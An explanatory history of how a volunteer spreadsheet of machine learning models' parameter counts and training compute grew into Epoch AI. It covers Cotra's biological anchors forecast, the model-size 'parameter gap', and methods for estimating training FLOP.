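# How volunteer spreadsheets of machine learning models became Epoch AI

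## What forecasters of AI needed to measure in 2020

Epoch AI is a research organisation that collects data on machine learning models to study how fast artificial intelligence is advancing. It grew out of a spreadsheet that a few volunteers started in 2021, in which they listed well-known models with their sizes, and then with the amount of computation used to train each one. In 2022 the group founded an organisation called Epoch, which said it wanted to clarify when and how "transformative" AI would arrive, meaning AI that changes society as much as the industrial revolution did.

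A style of forecasting that treats computation as the main input to AI connects a list of past models to that question. The fullest example in 2020 was Ajeya Cotra's draft report, *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*. Cotra wrote it as an analyst at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that later became Epoch's main funder and is now called Coefficient Giving.

### Parameters, compute and doubling times

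A machine learning model is a program that gets most of its behaviour from training instead of from explicit instructions. It contains many adjustable numbers, called parameters. In training, a computer runs the model on an example, measures how far the output is from a good one, and adjusts the parameters so that the model does slightly better next time. It repeats this an enormous number of times. The usual measure of a model's size is its parameter count. GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, has about 1.5 billion parameters.

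A model's size doesn't show how much it was trained. Training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, reflects both. Of two models with the same parameter count, one can take a hundred times as much compute if it is trained on a hundred times as many examples. Training compute is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, such as single additions or multiplications. FLOP/s is the number of operations per second and measures a chip's speed. FLOP relates to FLOP/s as distance does to speed. A machine that runs at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for a full day (86,400 seconds) performs about 8.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP.

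The totals vary so widely that forecasters count them in orders of magnitude (OOM), or factors of ten. AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, took about 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP to train, according to OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018). The most compute-intensive training run of 2019 was for AlphaStar, a system that plays the video game StarCraft. It took about 10²³ FLOP by Cotra's estimate, a little over five OOM more than AlexNet.

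Growth rates can be expressed as a doubling time or as orders of magnitude (OOM) per year. If training compute doubles every six months, it grows fourfold in a year, which is about 0.6 OOM because the base-ten logarithm of 4 is about 0.6. In general, a doubling is 0.301 OOM, so the doubling time in months equals 12 × 0.301 divided by the yearly growth in OOM. Moore's law, in the version where computing power doubles every two years, is 0.15 OOM a year, or annual growth of about 40%. Working in OOM lets forecasters add rates that they would otherwise have to multiply.

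### The biological anchors report

Open Philanthropy makes grants to reduce risks from AI, and which grants make sense depends partly on how soon transformative AI arrives. In the interview *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), Cotra told Daniel Filan that the important threshold was whether it had a plausible chance, in the tens of percent, of arriving within ten to twenty years. If it did, the foundation could bet on specifics, such as which institutions would build it and what kind of model they would use. If it didn't look plausible for thirty years, slower work would become more attractive, such as work with high-school students who might have careers in the field by then. Cotra wanted a more precise definition of transformative AI than a comparison with the industrial revolution, and chose economic growth ten times faster than today's, which would double the world economy every two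 and a half years instead of every twenty-five.

Cotra argued that forecasters couldn't simply compare what AI could do twenty years ago with what it can do now and extend the line, because people don't agree on what the vertical axis should be. One person might count the share of jobs that AI has automated, get 0.1%, and conclude that the rest is a thousand years off. Another might note that AI has mastered vision, hearing, movement and language, and think that these only need to be combined. Compute at least has a unit, but Filan suggested that using it might be false precision if nobody knows the answer. Cotra replied that the measurable quantities carry some information, enough to narrow the forecast from "between one year and a thousand" to something more like ten to eighty years.

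Cotra accepted the limits of this choice. The report estimates when someone could afford the compute to train a single model that would transform the economy once many copies of it were at work. A collection of smaller, specialised systems might transform the economy sooner, or the right training data or environments might still be missing when the compute became affordable.

*Grokking bioanchors*, Epoch AI's 2022 summary of the report, divides it into two questions: how much compute it would take to train a transformative model with 2020 methods, and when a developer could afford that much.

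Nobody had trained such a model, so Cotra used biology to estimate how much compute it would require. The simplest comparison is with a person growing up. If a brain performs about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, and a person takes about 10⁹ seconds (32 years) to reach peak productivity, the total is 10²⁴ FLOP. This is only ten times the figure for AlphaStar, and Cotra thought it much too low, because models learn far less from each experience than people do. GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020, trained on roughly a hundred human lifetimes' worth of reading, and AlphaStar on ten thousand lifetimes of experience. Cotra therefore placed the median for this "lifetime anchor" three OOM higher, then raised it again after largely discounting amounts of compute that companies could already afford. The highest estimate came from evolution. About 10¹⁶ seconds have passed since the first neurons, and Cotra guessed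 that our ancestors alive at any one time together performed 10²⁵ FLOP/s, which gives 10⁴¹ FLOP.

The four anchors in between start from the size of the model and work out the cost of training it:

training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

Here F is the computation the model performs per "subjective second", the time it takes to process as much material as a person would in one second. Cotra put F at about 10¹⁶ FLOP, ten times the estimate for the brain, reasoning that human designs tend to be less efficient than nature's. P is the parameter count, which came to about 3 × 10¹⁴ for a brain-sized neural network. K × P^α is the number of data points needed to train a model of that size. Cotra fitted this relationship to evidence from existing models, with α at around 0.8.

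H is the horizon length, roughly how long the model must act before anyone can tell whether it did well. A language model that predicts the next word gets feedback almost at once, a StarCraft player may get it after a ten-minute game, and an animal under natural selection gets it after years, when it has or hasn't reproduced. The compute requirement is proportional to H, so moving from one second to one year raises it by about 7.5 orders of magnitude. Cotra called horizon length the biggest source of uncertainty in the neural network anchors, and split them into short, medium and long versions to cover it.

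| Anchor | Comparison or assumption | Median requirement (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | A human brain growing to adulthood | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | Feedback after about 32 seconds | 10³¹ | 20% |
| Genome | As many parameters as the genome has bytes | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | Feedback after about 9 hours | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | Feedback after about a year | 10³⁸ | 15% |
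| Evolution | All ancestral nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

The last 10% covers the possibility that even the evolution anchor is too low. Cotra combined the anchors into a single probability distribution, which spans about 22 orders of magnitude. The weights are judgement calls, and almost all the criticism Cotra received was about them. Equal weights would have left the median much the same but changed the estimated chances of transformative AI within five or ten years. This mattered because Open Philanthropy cared most about the near term.

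The report compares this distribution with three projections, because in 2020 most of the requirements were far out of reach. Holden Karnofsky estimated in *Forecasting transformative AI* that training a model ten times the size of a human brain on tasks that take days or months would cost around a million trillion dollars, far more than all the wealth in the world. Cotra assumed that the price of compute would halve every two and a half years, levelling off after an improvement of six orders of magnitude. She also assumed that better algorithms would halve the compute needed for a given result every two to three years, up to a limit that varied by anchor, and that from 2025 spending on the largest training run would double every two years until it reached 1% of the GDP of the richest country.

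Those rates are about 0.12 OOM a year for prices, 0.10 to 0.15 for algorithms and 0.15 for spending. They add up to roughly 0.4, so the effective compute a developer can buy grows about two and a half times a year. At that pace a gap of eight OOM closes in twenty years. At 0.6 it closes in a little over thirteen, so an error of 0.2 OOM a year moves the forecast by nearly seven years. Cotra recalled in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022) that the whole exercise gave about a 15% chance of transformative AI by 2036 and a median of around 2050. In 2025 John Crox compared Cotra's estimates with data from Epoch and found that Cotra had set the growth in effective compute too low, according to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*

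Records of past models could improve some of these inputs much more than others. A list of models with dates and training compute gives the growth of the largest runs directly. Combined with hardware prices, it gives an estimate of spending, and with test scores, it shows how much less compute newer methods need for the same result. Records also helped with parts of the requirement, such as how data needs rise with parameter count. But no list of models can establish how many FLOP/s a brain performs, what horizon length a transformative task would need, which anchor to believe, or when a trend will stop. The 1% ceiling on spending, for example, came from a comparison with the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* says that Cotra's effort had gone mostly into the requirement, with relatively little left for prices, algorithms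 and spending. *Transformative AI and Compute*, a series of posts on the hardware side of the question, notes that Cotra considered the price forecast probably the least informed part of the model. Cotra's cover note, *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020), warned that many of the inputs were not pinned down well. Collecting records could therefore improve some neglected inputs, but it would leave most of the 22 OOM untouched.

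### The public data

The public evidence on training compute came largely from OpenAI's post of May 2018. Its chart labelled 15 models, from AlexNet to the game-playing systems AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero. The compute used in the largest runs had grown 300,000-fold since 2012, doubling every 3.4 months, or slightly more than one OOM a year. OpenAI either counted the operations in a model's design or multiplied the number of chips by their speed, the training time and an assumed efficiency, usually a third. The two methods agreed to within 10% for AlexNet, and OpenAI aimed to be right within a factor of two or three, so the individual estimates were probably good enough. The selection of models was weaker, because it was limited to well-known results that had used a lot of compute for their time and had published enough detail for an estimate. AI Impacts' *Reinterpreting "AI and Compute"* pointed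 out that such data describe only the best-resourced projects. With so few points, a handful of extreme systems can also skew the trend. A larger dataset later led Epoch AI to a doubling time of about six months. AI Impacts' *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results* nevertheless repeated OpenAI's figure, noting that nobody there had checked the calculations or looked for other reports. By July, Ryan Carey was using it in *Interpreting AI compute trends* (2018) to work out how long such growth could last. OpenAI later extended the chart back to 1959, with rougher estimates. Jaime Sevilla, one of the volunteers behind the spreadsheet, told Filan in *Jaime Sevilla on Forecasting AI* that it had been frustrating to hear people discuss the progress of AI with so few numbers, when the models were already there to study.

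## The parameter-count spreadsheet of 2021

In 2020, after degrees in mathematics and computer engineering in Madrid, Sevilla began a PhD in artificial intelligence at the University of Aberdeen, but COVID-19 restrictions kept him at home. According to Henshall (2024), in *The Researcher Trying to Glimpse the Future of AI*, this gave him time to think about where AI was heading. He was surprised that nobody was analysing its trends systematically, so he decided to do it himself. Even OpenAI's extended chart had only about 25 models. Nobody was planning an organisation at this stage. In Hear This Idea's *Jaime Sevilla on Trends in Machine Learning*, a 2023 interview, Sevilla described his list of models as one of several small investigations he ran alongside a doctorate on technological forecasting.

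Pablo Villalobos worked on the spreadsheet with Sevilla. He had been in the audience when Sevilla, then in his first year at university, returned to his old high school to give a talk on rationality and AI. The two spent their spare hours going through papers. Sevilla told Filan that they began by writing down the size of each model and the resources used to train it for about a hundred important papers. In practice, they recorded the sizes first, and in 2021 they still hoped to add compute and the amount of training data.

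Parameter counts came first because they are easy to find. Many papers state the count, and readers can usually calculate it from the model's design when a paper doesn't. For example, the last layer of AlexNet connects 4,096 inputs to 1,000 outputs, one for each object category. Each connection has a weight and each output has one additional parameter, which makes 4,097,000 parameters. Counting the other layers the same way brings the total to about 60 million. To calculate training compute, readers also need the paper to describe the training run.

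In the first half of 2021, when the spreadsheet had more than 100 entries, Sevilla posted a call for help on LessWrong, a discussion forum where many members follow AI closely. He asked readers to send in systems and tell him about any similar earlier work. Each entry needed a reference, a date, the system's domain (language, vision, games and so on), its main task, and a parameter count with enough explanation for someone else to check it. The criteria for inclusion were loose. Sevilla and Villalobos had been looking for papers with over 1,000 citations, systems that beat the previous best result by more than 10%, and anything of historical importance, which they admitted was subjective.

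People who joined the project would spend an hour a week on it. The goal was to include one system for every year from 2000 to 2020 in each main domain, or about 60 systems if the main domains were language, vision and games. The list already had more systems than that, so the goal was more to cover years with few entries than to lengthen the list. Anyone who could work out the parameter count of a network like AlexNet from its description was qualified, and Sevilla thought the work would suit people who wanted an excuse to skim old AI papers.

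Juan Felipe Cerón had joined as the third author by June. Girish Sastry, who had led OpenAI's extension of its compute chart to older systems, advised the project at the beginning. Haydn Belfield, Pablo Moreno and Ehud Reiter discussed the project with the three authors and suggested systems to include. The authors thanked the Spanish branch of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, for creating a space where projects like this could start. A Marie Curie grant from the European Union's Horizon 2020 programme funded Sevilla's work.

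### The June 2021 dataset

The three published the list on 19 June 2021 with a commentary, which is now Epoch AI's *Parameter Counts in Machine Learning*. The list covered 139 systems from 1952 to 2021, only 25 of them from before 2000. Most were neural networks, and some were older statistical methods. The three believed it was the biggest public dataset of its kind.

The admission rules had changed a little since the call. A system could now qualify if it had more than 1,000 citations, if it had won an award such as paper of the year, or if later papers treated it as seminal. Developers often publish one design at several sizes, and in those cases the volunteers recorded either the paper's main version or the largest. Occasionally they recorded more than one, for instance when developers had trained different versions for different tasks.

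The volunteers acknowledged that their selection was skewed. It favoured academic papers, because companies publish less about commercial systems, and it favoured recent papers and papers in English. It included few systems for speech recognition, recommendations or self-driving. It also favoured systems the volunteers found interesting and papers where the parameter count was easy to find, especially those written to test how large a model could get.

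Leaving out speech recognition makes the list less complete, but it doesn't necessarily distort the growth rate in language or vision. The preference for models built to test the limits of size probably exaggerates growth in language models, because such models became common in language research in the same years that the list shows language models growing rapidly. Recording the largest version of each design also exaggerates growth if older papers tended to describe only one size.

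The volunteers had read hundreds of technical papers to fill in the spreadsheet and thought it quite likely that they had made mistakes. They offered $5 for each error found or system added, up to $600 in total, which would have paid for 120 submissions to a list of 139 systems. Sevilla (2021) sought more volunteers in *Parameter counts in Machine Learning*, a short notice posted on the Effective Altruism Forum on 1 July. They would attend weekly meetings, read assigned papers and record the details in a spreadsheet. He recommended the work as a first project for anyone interested in machine learning.

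### Two tentative findings

The volunteers hoped the list would help separate two sources of progress, better methods and larger models. Both usually contribute when a 2020 model beats a 2010 model, and forecasters who project algorithms and spending separately, as Cotra did, want to know how much each contributes. The three volunteers used parameter count as a stand-in for a model's complexity and drew two conclusions, which they said were only weakly supported.

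The volunteers found no break in the growth of model sizes around 2011 and 2012, when deep learning (the use of neural networks with many layers) took off. That takeoff is usually dated to AlexNet's success. Sizes had been growing before then, and they kept growing at much the same pace in every domain on the list. The volunteers inferred that deep learning was less of a new paradigm than it seemed. In their view, machine learning had been improving steadily and overtook other methods around then. They thought this counted against the view that an algorithmic improvement had caused the deep learning revolution.

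That inference is hard to accept on this evidence. If results improved suddenly in 2012 while model sizes kept to their old trend, then size can't explain the improvement, and a better algorithm, more training data or more compute becomes a more likely explanation. The volunteers' account holds only if performance also rose smoothly. It may have, but the list contained dates and sizes and no test scores. The data before 2012 were also sparse, so the volunteers could have missed a modest break in the trend.

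The volunteers also concluded that language models began to grow much faster at some point between 2016 and 2018. This conclusion looks much more solid than the first. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters in 2020, about 100 times as many as GPT-2 had the year before, and that jump is there whichever trend line is chosen. The volunteers left the cause open. Researchers might have noticed that larger models did better, or new designs such as the transformer, the type of network behind GPT-3, might have made better use of extra size.

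The post gives two estimates of how much faster model sizes grew after the change. Before it, sizes had doubled every 18 to 24 months. Afterwards, language models doubled in size every 4 to 8 months according to the summary, but every 3 to 5 months according to an "eyeball estimate" further down. Over five years, doubling every 8 months multiplies model size by about 180, while doubling every 3 months multiplies it by about a million.

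Sevilla most likely changed the doubling time in one place and overlooked the other when he corrected the post, though it isn't clear which range is older. A reader had commented that the trend lines fitted the points badly and seemed to follow the largest recent models too closely. Sevilla looked into it and agreed. The charting software had fitted an exponential curve to the raw parameter counts instead of a straight line to their logarithms. On raw counts, a curve that misses GPT-3 by 10% is off by 17.5 billion parameters, while one that misses AlexNet by a factor of ten is off by only 540 million. Least squares, the usual way of fitting a line, penalises the square of each miss, so the GPT-3 miss counts for about a thousand times as much as the AlexNet miss. With logarithms, the AlexNet miss counts for far more than the GPT-3 miss, as it should. Sevilla corrected the graphs and revised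 the estimates to match.

Another reader suggested deleting every model that hadn't set a record for size in its domain. AI forecasters care about how big the biggest model will be in a given year, and a line through all the notable models gives something closer to the average. The record-holders are also the models that matter for the biological anchors approach. Sevilla saw the point but thought the result would be fragile, because a single early outlier can change a trend based on a few record-holders. In an earlier paper on quantum computing, he had dealt with this problem by bootstrapping, which means refitting the trend to many random resamplings of the data and reporting the range of growth rates, but he didn't plan to do that here.

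### Whether parameters are comparable

Gwern, a pseudonymous writer who follows the scaling of language models closely, had raised a more basic objection in the replies to the first call for volunteers. Gwern noticed that two Google models on the list, Switch and GShard, stood out from the rest. Both are mixture-of-experts models, which contain many smaller networks, or experts, and pass each input through only a few of them. In an ordinary "dense" model such as GPT-3, practically every parameter is used for every input. Gwern argued that the parameters of a mixture-of-experts model are therefore "weaker", and that counting them alongside GPT-3's is misleading.

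Gwern illustrated this with rough figures for Switch of perhaps 1.3 trillion parameters in total, with about 20 billion used on any one input. GPT-3 uses all of its 175 billion. Switch is therefore more than seven times as large as GPT-3 on a chart of total parameters, but about a ninth of the size on a chart of parameters in use. *Trillions of Parameters* gives a higher published total of 1.6 trillion, which widens the gap between the two measures.

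Sevilla said that this made sense and asked whether Switch's parameters were weaker because they were stored with less precision or because most of them were idle. He also asked what classification of parameters would be useful. Gwern answered that the cause was idleness and not precision, since a parameter that doesn't run can hardly contribute to the output. Gwern also suspected that such models rely more on memorising and learn fewer deep abstractions, but called this much more speculative. As a remedy, Gwern proposed plotting training compute, or the ratio of compute to parameters.

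The June post included a warning about mixture-of-experts models but did not exclude them. The distinction between total and active parameters has since become standard. Epoch AI later wrote that a mixture-of-experts model costs less to run than a dense model with the same total number of parameters, but more than a dense model with the same number of active parameters.

Gwern pointed out that embeddings have the same problem as mixture-of-experts models. Embeddings are tables that store a list of numbers for every word or item a model might process. Such a table can hold billions of parameters, but a single input uses only a handful of them. The biggest system the volunteers found was a Facebook recommender with 12 trillion parameters, and recommenders of this type keep most of their parameters in embeddings. Word2Vec, a word-embedding model from 2013, stands out among early language models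 for the same reason.

Parameter count can also understate compute, because some models use each parameter many times. AlexNet's first layer has only about 35,000 parameters, but it applies them at 3,025 positions across the image, so it performs about 25 times as many multiplications as the last layer, which has 4.1 million parameters. The effect is much larger in game-playing systems. AlphaZero, which learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself, has fewer parameters than AlexNet but took almost five orders of magnitude more compute to train. Readers of the June post tried to explain the difference. On a Go board, AlphaZero uses a typical parameter at all 361 points, which takes about 722 operations, while they guessed 10 to 15 operations per parameter for AlexNet. That accounts for a factor of about 50. AlphaZero also has to generate its own training games, running its network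 about 800 times for each of the roughly 200 moves in a game.

The volunteers had been puzzled that game-playing models were so small, since playing games seems harder than labelling pictures. The comparison with AlphaZero largely explains this, and also casts doubt on what the jump in language model sizes meant. One reader suggested that the largest experiments had moved from vision (2012 to 2015) to games (2015 to 2019) and then to language, while their compute grew steadily. Game-playing models need fewer parameters for a given amount of compute than language models do, so the largest model sizes would have stalled for a few years and then shot up around 2019 even if the pace of scaling had not changed. The reader conceded that the theory fits vision poorly, because AlexNet's success should have produced a similar jump there. If the theory is even partly right, the acceleration reflects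 a change in what laboratories were building as well as faster growth.

People kept using the counts anyway. *Parameters in notable artificial intelligence systems* (Giattino, Mathieu and colleagues, 2023), a data page on Our World in Data, still charted them from Epoch AI's data in April 2026.

### The parameter gap

By July 2022 the volunteers had founded Epoch. Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues (2022) replaced the eyeball estimates with fitted trends in *Machine Learning Model Sizes and the Parameter Gap*. The list had grown to 238 systems, though their summary on Epoch's website gives 237. To be included, a system now had to meet at least one of four conditions: over 1,000 citations, widely accepted historical importance, an improvement on the best result in a relevant test, or use in an important product such as a popular search engine.

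| Systems | Number | Growth (OOM a year) | Doubling time | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1952 to 2018 | 109 | 0.1 | About 40 months | 0.62 |
| 2018 to 2022, all | 129 | 0.9 | About 4 months | 0.31 |
| 2018 to 2022, up to 20 billion parameters | 102 | 0.5 | About 8 months | 0.25 |
| 2018 to 2022, from 70 billion parameters | 27 | About 0 | No clear trend | 0.00 |

R² is the share of the variation in size (on a logarithmic scale) that the trend line explains, so even the best of these fits leaves more than a third of it unexplained.

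The paper confirmed the acceleration and dated it to the middle of 2018. The fitted doubling time of four months falls within both of the ranges from 2021. Growth had also sped up outside language, though less in vision, while the growth of game-playing systems had slowed. The earlier growth now looked slower than the first estimate of a doubling every 18 to 24 months, at least partly because the new line started in 1952 instead of 2000. Villalobos and colleagues drew one line from 1952 to 2018, which assumes the supposed continuity through 2012 without really testing for it. They also cautioned that 80% of their systems dated from after 2010, so the data were reliable only for the last decade or so. That caution applies at least as strongly to the 2021 finding.

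They also noticed that growth in model size had sped up about three years later than growth in training compute, for which Epoch had found a similar acceleration around 2015. Like the reader of the 2021 post, they attributed the change to a shift of interest toward language, where models are large relative to the compute used to train them.

The growth rate of 0.9 OOM a year in the lower half of the table comes from treating all the recent systems as one group. Villalobos and colleagues thought there might be two groups: smaller models that grew at 0.5 OOM a year, and very large ones that had appeared in 2020 with GPT-3 and hadn't grown since. They acknowledged that splitting so few systems into so many groups risks finding patterns in noise, but the choice makes a large difference to forecasts. Cotra's brain-sized network would have about 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, 3.2 OOM more than GPT-3. Models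 would reach that size in under four years at 0.9 OOM a year, in six and a half years at 0.5, and never if the largest ones had really stopped growing.

Almost no models had between 20 and 70 billion parameters, the range separating the two clusters. Derek Jones had noticed this "parameter gap" earlier. To test whether it could be due to chance, Villalobos and colleagues generated 10,000 simulated datasets with the same 238 dates, assuming that model sizes follow one exponential trend with random scatter. In each dataset, they measured the widest gap with at least ten models on either side. A gap as wide as the real one had a probability of about 1 in 100,000.

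That figure overstates the case, because ten thousand simulations can't measure a probability so small without extrapolation, and the assumption of a single trend conflicts with the paper's own finding that growth changed in 2018. When the researchers repeated the exercise with language models alone, the probability rose to 0.02. For the mixed category of other models it was 0.23, which is too high to be evidence of a gap. So there probably was a real gap in language models, but the evidence is limited to 71 systems, of which 12 were above the gap.

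The list's rules also helped keep the range empty. By 2022 the researchers recorded only the largest model from each paper, which excluded a 39-billion-parameter version of HyperCLOVA, a Korean language model, and a 62-billion-parameter version of Google's PaLM. A 52-billion-parameter model from Anthropic didn't meet the conditions for notability. Villalobos and colleagues wrote that these exclusions still don't explain why so few papers had their largest model in that range.

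They considered five explanations for the gap. Jones had suggested that at around 50 billion parameters, specialised computing facilities become cheaper than rented, ordinary cloud hardware. But developers had trained most of the models on both sides of the gap with chips that anyone could rent. A divide between rich companies and poor universities couldn't explain the gap either, because leading laboratories had produced many of the smaller models, and companies that could afford any size had still avoided the sizes in the gap.

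Memory was a better candidate. Training commonly takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, far more than the parameters themselves occupy, so a chip with 32 gigabytes can train a model of about 2 billion parameters. Machines with 8 or 16 such chips can train models of up to about 20 billion. Anything larger has to be split between machines, over slower connections, which takes a lot of engineering work. Once a team has done that work, it can go well beyond 20 billion with little extra effort, so there is little reason to stop just over the threshold. Villalobos and colleagues were confident that the threshold existed but unsure that crossing it took enough effort to matter, since none of the practitioners they wrote to had named it as a major factor in their decisions.

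Running a finished model has a similar threshold, because one chip can hold 20 billion parameters but not 40 billion. EleutherAI, a research collective that wants advanced language models to be widely available, told the researchers that this was why it stopped at 20 billion. Meta released OPT-175B with the same aim, even though that model needs 16 chips to run.

Villalobos and colleagues found competition to be the best-supported explanation. GPT-3 was ten times larger than any language model before it. Developers who wanted to beat it at generating text needed either a model at least as large or a new insight, while others had no reason to build one nearly that big. Most of the models above the gap had indeed set records for generating English or Chinese text, while those below it tended to serve other languages or narrower tasks, or to introduce a new technique. But competition doesn't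 by itself explain why no gap followed Word2Vec, which had also been ten times larger than its predecessors. The researchers suggested that GPT-3 differed because it was much more expensive to train, and because by 2020 developers had learned to expect better results from larger models. They weren't confident that the explanation accounted for the whole gap.

If "Machine Learning Model Sizes and the Parameter Gap" is right, a single well-funded developer can change what everyone else works on by making a jump in model size that forces some rivals to spend more and persuades others to leave the field. The paper predicted that the gap would close within a couple of years. It had already narrowed from one order of magnitude in 2020 to 0.54 orders of magnitude in 2022, and in February 2023 Meta released LLaMA, whose largest version, with 65 billion parameters, fell inside the gap.

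## From parameter counts to training compute, 2021 to early 2022

Sevilla had admitted in the first call for volunteers, *Parameter count of ML systems through time*, that parameter count was "hardly the most important metric". After the June 2021 release, the group turned to training compute, as Gwern had suggested. Compute puts a game-playing model and a language model on the same scale, which parameter counts can't do. Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022) gave another reason in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*: progress in machine learning depends on compute, data and algorithms, and compute is the easiest to quantify.

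The volunteers also began to record how much data each model had trained on. Sevilla told Hear This Idea that compute and data are the two main ingredients of a model's performance, though a shortage of data had rarely held developers back until then. Dataset sizes also helped in estimating compute, because one method requires the number of training examples.

### The people who joined

According to Sevilla, the group grew because its first publications attracted attention and other people wanted to contribute. The 2021 dataset has nine authors: the three who wrote the June post, plus Matthew Burtell, Lennart Heim, Amogh Nanjajjar, Anson Ho, Tamay Besiroglu and Marius Hobbhahn.

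Heim knew the hardware and wrote *Transformative AI and Compute*, the series that discusses Cotra's price forecast. He did part of his work on compute trends during a summer fellowship at the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative in 2021, and by early 2022 he was at the Centre for the Governance of AI. Hobbhahn, who was at the University of Tübingen, ran the group's experiments. Ho, who studied physics at the University of St Andrews, and Besiroglu, who was at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, co-wrote the group's guide to estimating compute and commented on Hobbhahn's work. Jean-Stanislas Denain gathered data on GPUs, the graphics chips that developers commonly use for training. Epoch's *Parameter, Compute and Data Trends in Machine Learning* (2022), an old copy of the spreadsheet, credits 20 people with collecting the data, including Epoch employees and outside collaborators.

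Danny Hernandez and Girish Sastry, who had worked on OpenAI's analyses, answered the group's questions about estimating compute. Three other projects that tracked models (Akronomicon, Computer Progress and AI Tracker) let the group include parts of their data.

### Estimating compute from the hardware

Papers often leave out training compute, so the volunteers had to reconstruct it. Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating training compute of Deep Learning models*, a guide published on 20 January, explained two ways of doing so. OpenAI had used both in 2018. One starts from the machines:

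training compute = number of chips × peak FLOP/s × utilisation rate × training time

Peak FLOP/s is the speed on the manufacturer's data sheet. No training run reaches it, because chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from other chips, and the work rarely divides perfectly among a chip's many processing units. The utilisation rate is the share of the peak that a run achieves.

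AlexNet is a good example because its developers described their hardware. Training took five to six days on two GTX 580 graphics cards. In the worked examples to *AI and compute*, OpenAI put the peak speed of each card at 1.58 × 10¹² FLOP/s. At that speed, two cards would perform 1.50 × 10¹⁸ FLOP over 5.5 days, or 475,200 seconds. OpenAI assumed a utilisation rate of 33%, which reduces the total to 5.0 × 10¹⁷ FLOP.

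Most of these inputs add little uncertainty. Using five or six days instead of 5.5 changes the estimate by 9%. In two other calculations, OpenAI used a slightly lower speed for the same card, 1.54 × 10¹² FLOP/s, but the difference is under 3%. The utilisation rate is less certain, because OpenAI based it on its own experience and not on anything in the AlexNet paper. The estimate is proportional to this rate, so AlexNet would have taken 1.5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP at 10% utilisation and 1.1 × 10¹⁸ at 75%.

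For newer chips the number format can matter even more. Chips can store a number in 32 bits or, less precisely, in 16, and many are much faster with 16. In the 2018 papers the group examined, the average peak speed was 9.4 × 10¹² FLOP/s with 32 bits and 1.1 × 10¹⁴ with 16, a factor of almost 12. Authors don't always report which format they used. The guide recommends assuming 32 bits for work before 2019, and the fastest suitable format for large models from companies, which have engineers to optimise their training runs. Most of the PhD students the group asked hadn't tried to optimise theirs.

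The guide applies these rules to Image GPT, a 2020 model from OpenAI that generates pictures. OpenAI reported that one version, iGPT-L, trained for about 2,500 V100-days, the equivalent of one V100 chip running for 2,500 days, but didn't report the number format. The guide assumes 16-bit numbers, a peak of 1.25 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s and 30% utilisation, which gives a total of 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP.

For papers that don't name the chip, Sevilla and colleagues suggested using the average speed of the chips in other papers from the same year. Their averages are shaky because they came from only 35 papers over ten years. The 32-bit average rises sevenfold between 2018 and 2019 and then falls in 2020, so it probably depends a good deal on which papers happened to be in the sample.

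### Estimating compute from the model

The other method ignores the hardware and counts the arithmetic:

training compute = FLOP per forward pass × 3 × examples processed

In a forward pass, the computer runs the model on one example to get an output. In the backward pass, it then works out how each parameter contributed to the error. The backward pass takes about twice as many operations, so the two together take about three times as many as the forward pass alone. The number of examples processed is the size of the dataset multiplied by the number of times training goes through it. If a paper doesn't give the dataset's size, readers can often get it by multiplying the number of batches by the number of examples in each.

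Readers count the operations in a forward pass layer by layer. A fully connected layer with N inputs and M outputs has about N × M parameters. It multiplies each parameter by an input and adds the result to a running total, so it performs about 2 × N × M operations. AlexNet's last layer, with 4,096 inputs and 1,000 outputs, performs about 8.2 million. Its early layers reuse their parameters across the image, so they perform many more operations per parameter.

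OpenAI put AlexNet's forward pass at 0.75 billion multiply-adds per image. A multiply-add is one multiplication and one addition, so the forward pass takes 1.5 billion FLOP, and adding the backward pass brings this to 4.5 billion. AlexNet went through its 1.2 million training images 90 times, which makes 108 million image passes. Multiplying these by the FLOP per image gives 4.9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP for the whole training run.

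OpenAI's total was slightly lower, at 4.7 × 10¹⁷. That figure implies 0.725 billion multiply-adds per forward pass, so OpenAI had probably rounded the input for publication. Both totals are within 10% of the hardware estimate. If training AlexNet took 4.9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, the two cards ran at 32% of their peak, almost exactly the utilisation OpenAI had assumed.

Sevilla and colleagues recommended counting operations where possible, because utilisation is hard to estimate. But it's also easy to miscount by a factor of two, because some papers and programs count a multiply-add as one operation, while chip makers usually count it as two.

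One of the guide's examples contains a much larger error. It describes an imaginary network that processes sequences of 20 images, and puts the compute for the first layer at about 10¹² FLOP per image. The table of layers in Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, the version of the guide on the organisation's website, has a different formula for that type of layer, which gives only 1.6 × 10⁸. The formula in the example uses the size of the image where it should use the size of the small patch that the layer processes at a time. Correcting it reduces the total for the whole training run from 7.9 × 10¹⁸ FLOP to 1.1 × 10¹⁶, a factor of about 700. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a newer account of the same methods, still lists the faulty formula. No trend depends on this example, but a reader who used the formula for a real image classifier could get an estimate wrong by several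 orders of magnitude.

### Six operations per parameter

Language models allow a shortcut. They read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and a dense model uses practically every parameter once for each token. Each use takes one multiplication and one addition in the forward pass, and twice that in the backward pass. That makes six operations per parameter per token:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

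GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, and OpenAI trained it on 300 billion tokens. Multiplying 6 × 1.75 × 10¹¹ × 3 × 10¹¹ gives 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP. The token count already includes any repeats, so the calculation needs no further factor for multiple passes through the data. The total is about three times Cotra's estimate for AlphaStar and more than 600,000 times the figure for AlexNet. A single V100 at 30% utilisation would need more than 260 years to do the same work.

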